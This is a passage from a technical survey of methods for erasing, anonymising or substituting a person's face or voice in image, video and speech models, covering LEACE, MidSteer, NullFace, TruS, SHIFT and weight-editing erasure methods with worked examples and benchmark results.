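When the covariance is zero, the two groups have the same average activation. A linear predictor multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it also gives both groups the same average score. *LEACE* proves that no linear predictor can then beat a constant guess under any convex measure of error, a broad class that includes the standard ones for training classifiers. Conversely, if no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, the average activations must be equal.

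The theorem concerns affine edits, which multiply the activation by a fixed matrix A and add a fixed vector b. Among all such edits that leave zero covariance with the label, it finds the one with the smallest average squared change:

minimise E‖AX + b − X‖² subject to Cov(AX + b, Z) = 0

The solution is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

where W is a whitening matrix, W⁺ undoes the whitening, and P projects onto the direction of the label in the whitened space. Whitening rescales and mixes the numbers in an activation until they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. LEACE whitens the activations, projects out the direction that separates the two groups, and then reverses the whitening.

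An example adapted from *LEACE* shows what this gains. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 for an old face and −1 for a young one. The second number is the first plus 1 if the face is the target's, or minus 1 if it isn't. There are four equally common cases:

- old target: (1, 2)
- old other person: (1, 0)
- young target: (−1, 0)
- young other person: (−1, −2)

The target's pictures average (0, 1) and the others average (0, −1), so s = (0, 1). Projection sets the second number to zero, for an average squared change of 2. LEACE replaces the second number with a copy of the first, giving (1, 1) for both old faces and (−1, −1) for both young ones. Both methods make the two groups' averages equal, but the average squared change with LEACE is only 1. The second number held information about age as well as identity, and LEACE keeps the part that is predictable from the first number.

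*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that LEACE reduces to ordinary projection along s when the activations are standardised, meaning that they average zero and are already white. W is then the identity matrix. Projection is therefore the best possible affine erasure under those conditions, but using it on unstandardised activations may do more damage than necessary, as in the example.

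The requirement that activations average zero matters in practice because projection sets the component along s to zero, whatever is normal for other people, while LEACE moves both groups to the overall average, which depends on the mix of examples. In the earlier example, the target is at (3, 4) and other people are at (0, 4). If half the examples show the target, LEACE moves both averages to (1.5, 4), which gives everyone else some of the target's component. If only 1% show the target, it moves them to (0.03, 4). The theorem guarantees that a linear predictor can't distinguish the two groups, but not that the result looks like other people. A developer who wants that should fit the edit on data where the target is rare.

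A variant called SPLINCE adds a second constraint. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as removing the covariance with one label while preserving the covariance with another, and the second label could be the lookalike. In the two-number example, the only matrix that sends (1, 0) to zero and leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged turns (x, y) into (0.75y, y). This preserves the lookalike's direction, but it also leaves the target's activation, (3, 4), unchanged. Real activations have thousands of numbers, which leaves more room to separate two people, but protecting a lookalike still means keeping whatever the target shares with them.

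### Replacing one person with another

Erasing a person doesn't determine what the model will produce instead, so a developer may prefer to show a substitute. Researchers call this substitution concept switching.

One way to replace the target with a substitute is to reflect activations across the plane perpendicular to the direction from the substitute to the target. If a third number in each activation measures how much of the substitute it contains, the target's direction is (1, 0, 0) and the substitute's is (0, 0, 1). The unit vector from the substitute to the target is then (1, 0, −1)/√2, and the reflection swaps the first and third numbers. It turns the target's activation (3, 4, 0) into (0, 4, 3), as intended, but it also turns the substitute's direction (0, 0, 1) into (1, 0, 0), so anyone who asks for the substitute gets the target.

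Gaintseva and colleagues found the same thing when they used reflection to change horses to motorcycles in SDXL. It worked on prompts for horses, but on prompts for motorcycles it lowered the "motorcycle" score from 70.7 to 52.9 and raised the "horse" score from 51.8 to 68.3. A version based on LEACE, which reverses the sign of the covariance instead of setting it to zero, did almost as badly. That version is the smallest edit that swaps two concepts in both directions, and it assumes that every example belongs to one concept or the other. Neither the two-way swap nor that assumption suits a request to keep one person out of a system that can draw thousands of people.

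Their method, MidSteer, asks for a one-way change. With Z₁ as the label for the target and Z₂ as the label for the substitute, it finds the smallest affine edit such that

Cov(AX + b, Z₁) = Cov(X, Z₂)

After the edit, the activations vary with the target's label as they originally varied with the substitute's. If both people are equally common in the examples, the target's new average activation equals the substitute's original one. On the same test, MidSteer turned horses into motorcycles about as well as the other methods and left the score for motorcycles at 70.7.

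MidSteer has more requirements than erasure. The developer has to choose a substitute and supply examples of both people. The target also needs a nonzero covariance at the layer being edited, because otherwise there is nothing to map. The method works best when the two people have little in common, because if their directions overlap after whitening, the edit also shifts the substitute.

MidSteer also changes the lookalike. In the three-number example, with standardised activations, it leaves the substitute's direction unchanged but turns the lookalike from (0.6, 0.8, 0) into (0, 0.8, 0.6). The part of the lookalike that resembled the target now resembles the substitute. If the substitute is a real person, the edit puts some of their likeness into pictures of someone else, which creates a new problem of consent.

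### How far the guarantee reaches

LEACE guarantees that, on average over the data used to fit the edit, linear predictors can't use one layer's activations to tell whether the target is present. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear probe tested on the same data will perform at chance by construction, so that result isn't evidence about new examples.

The guarantee also doesn't cover nonlinear predictors. Suppose the target's appearance changed with age, so that pictures of them when young have activations near (−3, 4) and later pictures have activations near (3, 4), while pictures of other people have activations near (0, 4). The averages are equal, so the steering vector is zero and LEACE has nothing to remove. But a predictor that checks how far the first number is from zero can always identify the target. The later layers of a neural network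 are nonlinear, so in principle the model could use such a pattern. *LEACE* argues that linear erasure may often be enough because networks seem to store many features linearly. It also conjectures that no practical edit could block every nonlinear predictor without damaging the activations, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose.

Linear traces can also survive within subgroups. Suppose the target is a politician who wears a suit in most of their pictures. He et al. prove that when two yes-or-no labels are associated like this, an edit that hides one across the whole dataset must either destroy the linear signal for the other or leave a linear trace of the first among examples that share the same value of the second. After such an edit, a probe that fails on the full set of pictures might still find the politician among people in suits. The researchers tested LEACE on 85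 pairs of attributes in celebrity photos, and this leakage persisted in all four vision models they tried.

An edit at one layer may not be enough to change the output. In SDXL, Gaintseva and colleagues found that steering any single cross-attention layer had a negligible effect. Steering only the last 36 layers removed Van Gogh's style, but it removed Snoopy noticeably less well than steering all the layers did. They suspect that the late layers control texture, while a specific character also depends on earlier ones. A person's face probably depends on earlier layers too, as Snoopy does.

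Editing one layer changes the activations that later layers receive, so *LEACE* fits the layers in order, applying each edit before fitting the next. In some models, this made the activations at certain layers grow until the output was no longer a valid number. LEACE's projection can lengthen an activation, which ordinary projection never does. Blending the two fixed the problem.

The main test of this layer-by-layer procedure erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from language models. This made the models much worse at predicting text, while erasing random directions had little or no effect. Parts of speech are very broad concepts, and *LEACE* calls for experiments on much narrower ones. An individual person is far narrower, so the test is weak evidence of how well the procedure would work for one.

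A person may also enter the system through a photo or other reference sample instead of their name. A direction fitted on prompts that contain the name won't necessarily match the activations that a photo produces, and the sample may enter through layers that the developer never edited.

### Labelled examples and edited weights

Every method here needs labelled examples of the target. The image model could generate its own examples of Snoopy because it had already learned the name. If a private individual asks to be left out and the model hasn't learned their name, the developer would have to collect photos or recordings of them.

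The number of examples is moderate for a celebrity and large for most other people. CASteer used 50 pairs of prompts. For MidSteer, Gaintseva and colleagues used 1,000 examples of each concept, plus 50,000 general prompts to estimate the whitening matrix. The general prompts are unrelated to the target, so a developer can process them once per model and reuse the result for every request. About 5,000 general prompts would have been enough in the one language model where the researchers varied the number.

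Once the developer has computed the edit, applying it requires neither labels nor examples. It doesn't even have to run as a separate step. If the last operation in a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix M, the developer can replace M with

M_new = (I − ssᵀ)M

where I is the identity matrix and ssᵀ is the matrix that picks out the component along s. The new matrix has the same size as the old one, and the model runs at the same speed. The developer can fold in reflection, LEACE and MidSteer the same way, with a change to the layer's constant term where the edit needs one. Clipping is an exception, because it depends on the sign of each dot product and no fixed matrix can reproduce it.

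With projection folded into the weights, the layer can't produce any output along s, because sᵀM_new = 0. This makes the edit harder to undo than a filter that someone can switch off. But if the original matrix could produce output in every direction, s is now the only direction missing, so anyone with the edited weights can calculate it. They could then add the vector back in, which is the operation for imitating the person.

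## Steering away from a face or voice during generation

A direction fitted on someone's name may not work on a photo or recording of them. Two recent systems compute the direction from the photo or recording itself, so they can work for people the model never learned about. NullFace changes the face in a photo, and TruS interferes with voice cloning.

### Negating a face embedding

*NullFace* (Kung, Varanka and colleagues, 2025) is meant for people who want to share a photo without revealing who is in it. It starts with a version of Stable Diffusion that accepts an identity embedding, which normally makes the output look like a particular person. *NullFace* supplies the negative of that embedding instead, which pushes the output away from that person while keeping most of the pose, gaze and expression.

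To keep those features, the system first has to be able to redraw the original photo. The kind of diffusion process it uses adds a little random noise after each denoising step, so separate runs give different pictures. A procedure called inversion works out which noise would have led to this particular photo. The system takes a series of progressively noisier versions of the photo, and for each step t it computes

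z_t = (x_{t−1} − μ_t) / σ_t

where x_{t−1} is the next, slightly cleaner version, μ_t is the network's estimate of that version, and σ_t is the usual size of the noise. Suppose the estimate for one pixel is 0.50, the true value is 0.56 and σ is 0.1. The recorded noise is then 0.6, and adding 0.6 × 0.1 to the estimate gives 0.56 again. Replaying all the recorded noise reproduces the photo almost exactly.

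The system then denoises a second time with the same recorded noise, but makes two predictions at each step. One uses the negated embedding −λe, where e is the embedding that a face recognition model computes from the photo and λ is a strength setting. The other uses an empty embedding, which helps preserve the pose and expression. The system combines the two predictions using the usual guidance formula, with the negated embedding in place of a text prompt.

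In the main tests, λ was 1, the guidance weight w was 10, and the system left the embedding out of the first 70 steps. Leaving it out of fewer steps hides the person better but changes their pose more. Raising w also hides them better, but the faces look less realistic when w is 20.

Kung and colleagues ran NullFace on photos of 4,852 people from CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity faces, and 4,722 from FFHQ, a set of faces from Flickr. They checked whether two recognition models, neither of which had supplied the embeddings, could match each output to its original. AdaFace matched 0.21% of the CelebA-HQ faces, or about ten people, and 0.34% of the FFHQ faces. FaceNet matched 0.29% and 0.38%. These rates are low compared with the 10–11% that AdaFace matched after an older method, which paints a new face over the old one. But if each search covered all 4,852 originals, random guessing would succeed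 only about 0.02% of the time, so some trace of the original probably remains.

The rates also depend on which parts of the face the user keeps, for example to show a doctor a skin condition. The main tests kept the eyes and mouth. In a separate test on 1,000 people from each set, keeping the eyes and nose raised AdaFace's match rate to 31% on CelebA-HQ and 24% on FFHQ.

### What the opposite of a face is

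A stranger's embedding would usually have a cosine similarity to e close to 0, while −e has a similarity of −1, so probably no real person has an embedding near −e. The "opposite" of a face is therefore whatever the image model draws when given a vector unlike those of real faces. The model also doesn't use that vector purely as an identity, because the vector's length affects the output. Kung and colleagues found that raising λ from 0.33 to 1 moved the resulting faces further from the original, even though the direction of −λe, and so its cosine similarity to e, stayed the same.

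The recorded noise also links the output to the original photo. Kung and colleagues tested a version without inversion, which painted a face into an empty area using the same negated embedding. AdaFace's match rate on FFHQ fell from 0.5% to 0.1%, but expression, gaze and pose changed much more than with inversion. Some identifying information seems to be carried over with the features that NullFace is designed to keep.

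Negation may create another link, between different photos of the same person, because

cos(−a, −b) = cos(a, b)

If the embeddings of two photos of a woman have a similarity of 0.7, negating both embeddings leaves that similarity unchanged. Her anonymised photos might therefore all show a similar false face. Anyone who identified her in one of them, perhaps from the background, could look for that face elsewhere. The match rates don't measure this risk because they are based on comparing outputs with originals, not with each other.

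An attacker might also try to reverse the process, since negating −e gives back e. Kung and colleagues tested this by running anonymised photos through the system again. AdaFace's match rate rose from 0.08% to 0.31% on CelebA-HQ and from 0.11% to 0.35% on FFHQ, so the attack still failed almost every time. Kung and colleagues argue that an attacker wouldn't know the guidance settings, but that is weak protection when the code is public. Without the settings, an attacker could still compute the anonymised face's embedding, negate it, and search a collection of photos for the closest match. The paper's reported tests don't include this.

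In *Beyond Inference Intervention*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) train a diffusion model to handle identity separately from features such as expression, then give it a random identity vector perpendicular to the original instead of the opposite one. The new face is then about as similar to the original as a stranger's would be. It should also be harder to trace back, because a vector has only one opposite but a huge number of perpendicular vectors. They object to methods like NullFace mainly because the model learned identity and other features together, so changing identity during generation distorts the rest of the face. The drawback of their approach is that it requires a specially trained model.

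### Blocking a cloned voice

TruS, which Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, introduced, works on F5-TTS, an open model that reads a text aloud in the voice of a reference recording. The operator keeps a pool of embeddings of speakers who have opted out. If a user supplies a recording of one of them, TruS changes the model's activations while it generates the speech:

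1. In advance, the operator runs recordings of 30 retained speakers through the model and averages their activations at each layer and generation step. Call the average P.
2. When the opted-out speaker's recording arrives, the system takes the activation X at the same places and computes the direction from the average to the speaker, S = (X − P) / |X − P|.
3. It leaves out layers where X is unusually similar to P. In the remaining layers, it acts only at the steps where the two are less similar than that layer's average.
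4. At those points it replaces X with X − 1.2(X · S)S.

The last step is projection with a multiplier of 1.2 instead of 1. If X has a component of 5 along S, TruS subtracts 1.2 × 5 = 6 and leaves −1. Plain projection would leave 0, and reflection would leave −5. Lee and colleagues chose 1.2 by experiment to balance hiding the speaker against speech quality.

The overshoot can be larger than it looks, because the average speaker's component along S may not be zero. Suppose X is (5, 4) and P is (3, 4), so that S is (1, 0). Subtracting 2 from the speaker's component would bring it to the average speaker's 3, but TruS moves it from 5 to −1. TruS therefore doesn't replace the target's voice with an average one, and the operator doesn't choose the replacement.

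Lee and colleagues compared TruS with sample-guided unlearning (SGU) and teacher-guided unlearning (TGU), which retrain the model to stop copying particular speakers. They measured similarity by comparing embeddings of the generated speech and the reference recording, and word error as the percentage of words that a transcription model got wrong. The opted-out speakers in this comparison were ten people from F5-TTS's training data.

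| Method | Retraining, hours on two GPUs | Similarity, opted-out speakers | Similarity, retained speakers | Word error, opted-out speakers | Word error, retained speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS, unchanged | 0 | 0.657 | 0.678 | 3.36 | 1.95 |
| SGU | 48 | 0.106 | 0.290 | 3.70 | 2.12 |
| TGU | 430 | 0.510 | 0.549 | 4.03 | 2.21 |
| TruS | 0 | 0.477 | 0.678 | 3.25 | 1.95 |

SGU hid the opted-out speakers best, but it also ruined the model's ability to copy anyone else. TGU lowered similarity by 0.147 for opted-out speakers and by nearly as much, 0.129, for retained ones. TruS's much better scores on retained speakers don't test the method, because Lee and colleagues turned it on only for speakers they already knew had opted out. Its scores for everyone else are those of the unchanged model. SGU and TGU don't need to know who is speaking. Lee and colleagues also ran SGU and TGU themselves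 on F5-TTS, and both might do better in other setups.

The clearest advantage of TruS is that, unlike SGU and TGU, it covers people outside the training data, who Lee and colleagues expect will make most of the requests. For ten such speakers, TruS reduced similarity from 0.668 to 0.488, while word error rose from 2.03% to 3.26%, or about one more wrong word in every 80.

That drawback may be avoidable. When Lee and colleagues averaged 50 retained speakers instead of 30, similarity for the new speakers was 0.484 and word error was only 2.35. They kept 30 because 50 worked worse on speakers from the training data, raising their similarity from 0.477 to 0.525. Each group had only ten opted-out speakers, so it is hard to tell how much of this is chance.

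### Whether a similarity of 0.488 protects anyone

Lee and colleagues don't give a threshold above which their speaker recognition model would classify two recordings as the same person. Without one, we can't infer from a score of 0.488 how often the clone would fool a bank's voice check, let alone a relative.

The scale also shifts between sets of recordings. On a set of actors performing emotional speech, ordinary F5-TTS clones scored only 0.217, and TruS lowered this to 0.131. An unprotected clone in that test scored less than half as much as a protected one in the main test. (TruS barely changed the emotion in the voice, which is good for speech quality but may also help a scam call to sound convincing.)

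The comparison with the retrained models gives some reason for doubt. Lee and colleagues say that TGU, with a similarity score of 0.510, doesn't suppress identity enough, but TruS's score on the same speakers was not much lower, at 0.477. SGU scored 0.106, which shows how far similarity can fall when a model stops copying the speaker. A score of 0.488 is still closer to a normal clone's than to SGU's.

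Averages also understate what a determined user could get, because they can generate the same sentence fifty times and keep the most convincing version. TruS clearly makes clones worse, but this isn't good evidence that it would stop a clone from fooling someone's parents in a short, panicked call over a poor phone line. Testing that would require listeners who know the speaker, along with a voice verification system set to its normal threshold.

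### Negative prompts

In image models, the simplest way to steer away from someone is a negative prompt, which replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula with a description of what should not appear. If n is the target's name and c is what the user typed, the system computes

ε̂ = ε(x, n) + w · [ε(x, c) − ε(x, n)]

This method requires no training or examples, only a name that the model links to the person. It works worst when someone asks for the target. If the user types only the target's name, c and n are the same, the bracket is zero, and the system uses its ordinary prediction for that person.

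Longer prompts have a similar problem. As a rough model, suppose that naming the target adds one unit of their likeness to a prediction and that the units simply add up. At w = 7.5:

- A prompt that names the target gives 1 + 7.5 × (1 − 1) = 1 unit. An empty negative prompt would have given 7.5.
- A prompt that doesn't name the target gives 1 + 7.5 × (0 − 1) = −6.5 units.

The negative prompt weakens the target's likeness when a user asks for it, and steers strongly away from the target's features in all other pictures. Real networks aren't this linear, but the calculation suggests negative prompts are better at preventing accidental resemblance than at blocking requests for the person's likeness.

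There are few measurements of how negative prompts affect real people's faces, and the nearest evidence concerns artists' styles. Gaintseva and colleagues compared CASteer with Safe Latent Diffusion, a guidance method that they group with negative prompts. They asked Stable Diffusion 1.4 for pictures in an artist's style, then used GPT-4o to judge whether each picture matched it. GPT-4o recognised Van Gogh's style in 95% of pictures, with or without Safe Latent Diffusion. For Kelly McKernan, a contemporary artist, Safe Latent Diffusion reduced the share from 80% to 50%. CASteer reduced it to 25% for Van Gogh and 5% for McKernan, but GPT-4o also recognised other artists' styles moderately less often.

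Negative prompts also depend on a guidance step that some newer models lack. FLUX.1 [schnell], a distilled model trained to produce an image in a few steps, runs at a fixed guidance setting. Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026) point out in *SHIFT* that this makes it a poor fit for methods that rely on negative guidance.

### Activation steering in image models

Gaintseva and colleagues tested CASteer on a real person's face only once, using the prompt "A picture of Iron Man actor" to see whether removing Robert Downey Jr. also worked when the user described him instead of naming him. They show example images and report that CASteer removed its targets consistently, but they give no score for the actor. They could have used an identity embedding to measure whether the man in the images still looked like him. Human evaluators did check the images for Snoopy after his removal and still found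 him in 3.3% of them.

A service would have to block many people at once, and the results for removing several cartoon characters are less encouraging. To remove several concepts, CASteer first makes their directions perpendicular to one another so that it doesn't subtract the shared part twice. When Gaintseva and colleagues removed only Snoopy, the CLIP score for SpongeBob fell from 74.1 to 72.5. When they also removed Mickey Mouse, it fell to 68.3. Some of the extra damage may come from a particular resemblance between Mickey and SpongeBob, but each new target also removes a direction that the model may need to depict people who aren't blocked.

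SHIFT limits this damage by applying a direction only when the prompt seems relevant. Konovalova and colleagues designed it for FLUX.1, a family of models that process text and image tokens together and have no separate cross-attention layers for CASteer to steer. SHIFT subtracts the target's direction from the text activations after each of 19 blocks of layers. The strength depends on the cosine similarity between the text embeddings of the prompt and the target's name. SHIFT does nothing if the similarity is zero or below. Above zero, the strength rises with the similarity until it reaches a cap at 0.15. A small classifier, which estimates from the activations whether the target is still present, adjusts the strength further.

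This gate opened fully for every prompt that named Snoopy, but for only 1.5% of prompts about the five subjects the model was supposed to keep. SHIFT also worked when a prompt described Snoopy without naming him. His CLIP score fell from 24.6 to 17.0 for "Charlie Brown's dog", and from 28.0 to 14.4 when the prompt used his name.

A description works only if the text encoder has learned whom it refers to. The encoder probably hasn't learned this for a private individual, but then the model can't draw that person from the description either. The danger for private individuals comes from users who add a LoRA or a reference photo, which the gate can't check because it compares only text. The gate also can't distinguish between two people with the same name.

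Konovalova and colleagues didn't test SHIFT on real faces. They tested it on artists' styles in FLUX.1 [schnell], where it cut the share of pictures that GPT-4o attributed to Van Gogh from 80% to 20%, and to McKernan from 88% to 30%. In the McKernan test, recognition of the other contemporary artists also fell, from 86% to 75%. This happened despite a stricter threshold for styles, which they had added because many unrelated prompts are weakly similar to an artist's name.

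Each target requires computing time and storage. On one high-end graphics card, building a direction from 20 pairs of prompts took about eight minutes, so 1,000 people would take nearly six days. With 135 pairs, the stored files, mostly classifiers, took up 243 megabytes per concept, or about 243 gigabytes for 1,000 people. SHIFT leaves the model's weights unchanged, as Konovalova and colleagues state, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without SHIFT. The method therefore suits a company that runs the model on its own servers.

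### Recognising the target

All these methods need a representation of the target while they run, whether a name, an embedding or a set of directions. Most also need a way to tell when the target is involved. NullFace leaves that to the person who chooses the photo. CASteer with clipping uses the dot product in each patch of the image, and SHIFT uses its gate and classifiers. A negative prompt needs no such check, but it affects every image.

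In TruS, Lee and colleagues treat recognizing opted-out speakers as a separate problem and assume it has been solved. The system has to compare each user's recording with every opted-out speaker, so the chance of a false match grows with the number of speakers. Suppose a voice matcher confuses two different people once in 10,000 comparisons. If 50,000 people had opted out, an ordinary user's recording would falsely match about five of them, and TruS would distort almost every clone, including clones that people make of their own voices. For only about one user in 200 to be falsely matched, the matcher would have to confuse two people no more than once in ten million comparisons. The operator could require a closer match, but TruS would then miss more recordings of opted-out speakers, especially recordings that are noisy or that a user has altered to avoid a match.

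## Removing named people from image and video models

Because anyone who downloads a model can run it without steering, researchers have also looked for ways to edit the weights so that typing a person's name no longer produces that person's likeness. They call this concept erasure, a term that also covers some methods that change only activations. Nearly all tests on real people use celebrities, because the model must already connect the name with a face.

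### Two ways to edit the weights

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), fine-tunes a model so that the target's name leads to a neutral prediction. A frozen copy of the original model supplies the training signal, so the developer needs no photos of the person. Whenever the prompt c contains the name, training pushes the new model towards

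ε_new(x, c) = ε(x, ∅) − η · [ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)]

The right-hand side uses the frozen model's predictions, with the same symbols as the guidance formula, and η sets how strongly training pushes the model away from the name. At η = 0, the name has no more effect than an empty prompt, and at η = 1 it has the opposite of its original effect. In the earlier example, the empty prompt gave 0.20 for a pixel and the real prompt gave 0.24. Training with η = 1 lowers the real prompt's value to 0.16, so guidance at w = 7.5 gives 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.16 − 0.20) = −0.10, compared with 0.50 for the original model.

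Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2024), needs no training. It changes the key and value matrices that process the prompt in the cross-attention layers, so that the target's name gives the result that a substitute, such as "a person", used to give. The key matrix helps determine which words affect which parts of the picture, and the value matrix determines what each word contributes.

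Let W be one of these matrices. Let the columns of C₁ be the embeddings of the names to erase, C\* the embeddings of their substitutes, and C₀ the embeddings of names to keep. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, write UCE's objective as

minimise over Δ: ‖(W + Δ)C₁ − WC\*‖² + ‖(W + Δ)C₀ − WC₀‖²

The left term is small when each erased name gives its substitute's old output, and the right term is small when the retained names give the same output as before. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly, as long as the inverse exists:

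W_new = W(C\*C₁ᵀ + C₀C₀ᵀ)(C₁C₁ᵀ + C₀C₀ᵀ)⁻¹

Suppose embeddings have two numbers and W leaves them unchanged. The target is (1, 0), the substitute is (0, 1), and the only retained name is (0.6, 0.8). The edited matrix sends the target to (0, 1) and leaves the retained name unchanged. But a name the developer forgot to list, at (0.8, 0.6), moves to (0.45, 0.95). The objective protects only the listed names, so how well any other name is preserved depends on its similarity to them.

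MACE (mass concept erasure; Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combined the two approaches to erase many concepts at once. It makes a closed-form edit and then fine-tunes with LoRA. It also introduced the set of celebrities on which most later methods have been tested.

### The celebrity test

Sun and colleagues' version of the test uses 200 celebrities, 100 to erase and 100 to keep. They chose people whom an automatic classifier could reliably recognise in portraits generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4. After erasing 10, 50 or all 100 of the first group, they generated 500 pictures of the erased people and 500 of the retained people, using five prompt templates such as "a sketch of" and "an oil painting of" followed by the name. The open-source GIPHY Celebrity Detector then found the faces and gave the most likely name for each.

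This produces two scores. A_e is the share of pictures of erased people that the detector still recognises, which should be low, and A_s is the same share for retained people, which should be high. Researchers often combine them in a harmonic mean:

H = 2 / [1/(1 − A_e) + 1/A_s]

H is low if either part is bad. The unedited model draws retained people almost perfectly, but its H is only 10.5% because it also draws the ten targets.

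The table gives some of the results, all for Stable Diffusion 1.4. RECE is a later method that repeats a UCE-style edit to block other ways of generating the same concept.

| Method | Erased people recognised, 10 erased (%) | Retained people recognised, 10 erased (%) | Erased people recognised, 100 erased (%) | Retained people recognised, 100 erased (%) | Seconds to erase 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
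| Unedited model | 94.4 | 97.5 | 99.2 | 97.5 | – |
| ESD | 9.8 | 34.9 | 18.8 | 24.2 | 1,800 |
| UCE | 2.5 | 90.9 | 58.7 | 76.8 | 2.1 |
| RECE | 0.3 | 80.0 | 0.0 | 21.8 | 25 |
| MACE | 1.9 | 96.7 | 8.0 | 91.6 | 1,800 |
| Orthogonal erasure | 0.6 | 96.9 | 3.4 | 94.4 | 4.3 |

After RECE erased 100 celebrities, the detector recognised none of them, but it also failed to recognise nearly four fifths of the pictures of people the model was supposed to keep. ESD did serious damage even when erasing only ten people. UCE worked well for ten people but poorly for a hundred.

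### Rotating the weights

Sun and colleagues propose a method called orthogonal erasure. They attribute UCE's problems to the correction Δ it adds to the weights, which changes the lengths of the matrix's columns and the angles between them as well as their directions. In a small experiment with the word "cat", halving all the weights in the key and value matrices hardly affected the picture. Rotating each column separately ruined it, while rotating the whole matrix changed the cat but kept the image quality.

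They therefore multiply W by an orthogonal matrix P, which can rotate or reflect the columns but keeps all their lengths and the angles between them:

minimise over P: ‖PWC₁ − WC\*‖² + ‖PWC₀ − WC₀‖² subject to PᵀP = I

This is a standard problem with a known solution. If A contains the current outputs for all the names and B contains the desired outputs, the singular value decomposition BAᵀ = UΣVᵀ gives P = UVᵀ.

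A rotation preserves angles, so it can't send different people to the same substitute, such as turning a hundred celebrities into the single word "celebrity". The final version of the method treats the erased people as one group and turns the subspace spanned by their outputs away from everything perpendicular to the substitute. With 100 people erased, this lowered recognition of them from 7.6% to 3.4% and raised recognition of retained people from 91.4% to 94.4%. The drawback is that the model may draw something in between rather than the exact substitute.

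The improvement over the best earlier method is small. SPEED, another closed-form edit, scored 5.2% and 92.7% on the same test, so the newer method produced roughly nine fewer recognisable images of erased people in about 500 pictures.

Sun and colleagues also appear to have fitted the edit using the same 100 retained names on which they later tested it. Tripling the weight on the retained names raised their recognition from 89.6% to 94.4%, while recognition of erased people rose from 1.8% to 3.4%. If the fitting and test names were the same, the result shows that the method can keep 100 people recognizable when the developer lists them by name, but it is much weaker evidence about celebrities on neither list.

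### Pictures without a face

Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TEA* that the test counts a picture with no detectable face as one in which the detector didn't recognise the target. A method can therefore score well by producing an empty room, or a face so distorted that the detector misses it.

They checked this by measuring the face ratio, the share of pictures of erased people in which the detector finds any face. In each setting they erased one, five or ten people and generated 250 pictures. ESD's face ratio was between 66.0% and 73.6%, so at least a quarter of its pictures counted as successes without showing a face. UCE's ratio stayed above 98%. ESD may do badly because it pushes the picture away from the target, and much of what makes a picture look like a particular actor also makes it look like a face.

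Sun and colleagues seem to have left out pictures in which the detector found no face, because their percentages often don't correspond to a whole number of pictures out of 500 (3.44% would be 17.2 pictures). Leaving these out would avoid the false successes but hide how many faceless pictures a method produces. It could also help explain why the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 97.5% on retained people in their test and only 89.8% in Farashah and colleagues'. Scores from different papers are not safe to compare, even when the model and the detector are the same.

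Farashah and colleagues' own method, TEA (text encoder alignment), kept its face ratio at or above 96.8% in every setting. TEA edits only the text encoder. The developer writes ten prompts about each target, each with five neutral counterparts that keep the rest of the scene. A small second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the two kinds of prompt by their embeddings. The developer then trains the text encoder to make the two kinds harder for the discriminator to distinguish, while another training term keeps the neutral prompts' embeddings close to their original values.

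The reasoning behind this is a bound on how often the model can still draw the target:

R_target ≤ R_neutral + ½ d

R_target is the chance that a prompt about the target produces a picture of them, and R_neutral is the chance that a neutral prompt does. A classifier's gap is the difference between the shares of target and neutral prompts it flags from their embeddings, and d is twice the largest gap achieved by any classifier in a given class. If the best classifier flags 30% of the prompts about the target and 10% of the neutral ones, the gap is 0.2 and d is 0.4. If neutral prompts produce the target 1% of the time, prompts about the target can then do so at most 1% + 20% = 21% of the time. The bound requires a class of classifiers rich enough to capture how the image network responds to embeddings, and it covers only prompts like those in the two sets. Training reduces the gap but doesn't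 guarantee that it reaches any particular value.

The detector recognised erased people in fewer than 1% of TEA's pictures. Its recognition rate for 100 retained celebrities was 89.7% after TEA erased one person, almost the same as for the unedited model, but 82.6% after it erased ten. The training prompts covered only the targets and their neutral counterparts, so the retained celebrities seem to have had no individual protection. The loss of seven percentage points may therefore be a better guide to how erasure affects people who weren't targeted than the smaller losses for people whom a developer lists in advance for protection.

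TEA leaves the image network unchanged, so someone who restored the original text encoder could generate images of the person again. An attack with access to the edited model's weights still produced one of ten erased celebrities in 92% of attempts with ESD, 76% with UCE and 4% (two of 50 images) with TEA.

### What one face shares with the others

Removing one person from a model can damage its images of other people because all faces have a lot in common. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, describe this as a strong face prior, meaning that each celebrity's representation contains some of the model's general knowledge of how to draw a face. Removing everything associated with Bruce Lee would also remove part of what the model needs to draw Tom Cruise. Objects such as a teapot and a horse also share features, but fewer than two actors do.

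Upman and colleagues' results point in this direction, although they are not a clean comparison. The paper uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of two sets of pictures are more alike. After an earlier method called AdaVD removed Snoopy, the FID between the original and new pictures of five retained subjects ranged from 2.3 to 8.6. After AdaVD removed Bruce Lee, the FID ranged from 5.1 to 13.1 for four retained people.

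AdaVD projects the target's direction out of the value vectors in the cross-attention layers while the model runs. Upman and colleagues' method, CARE, works in the same place but first uses a few retained people to estimate which part of the direction is shared. It computes

Σ = BᵀB / M + γI and d = Σ⁻¹t

Here t is the target's value vector, the rows of B are the value vectors of M retained people (usually six), and γ is a setting. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks the parts of t along which the retained people have large values. CARE then removes d from each value vector v:

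v_new = v − δ · [(d · v) / (d · d)] · d

The gate δ is close to zero when v is unlike the target's vector.

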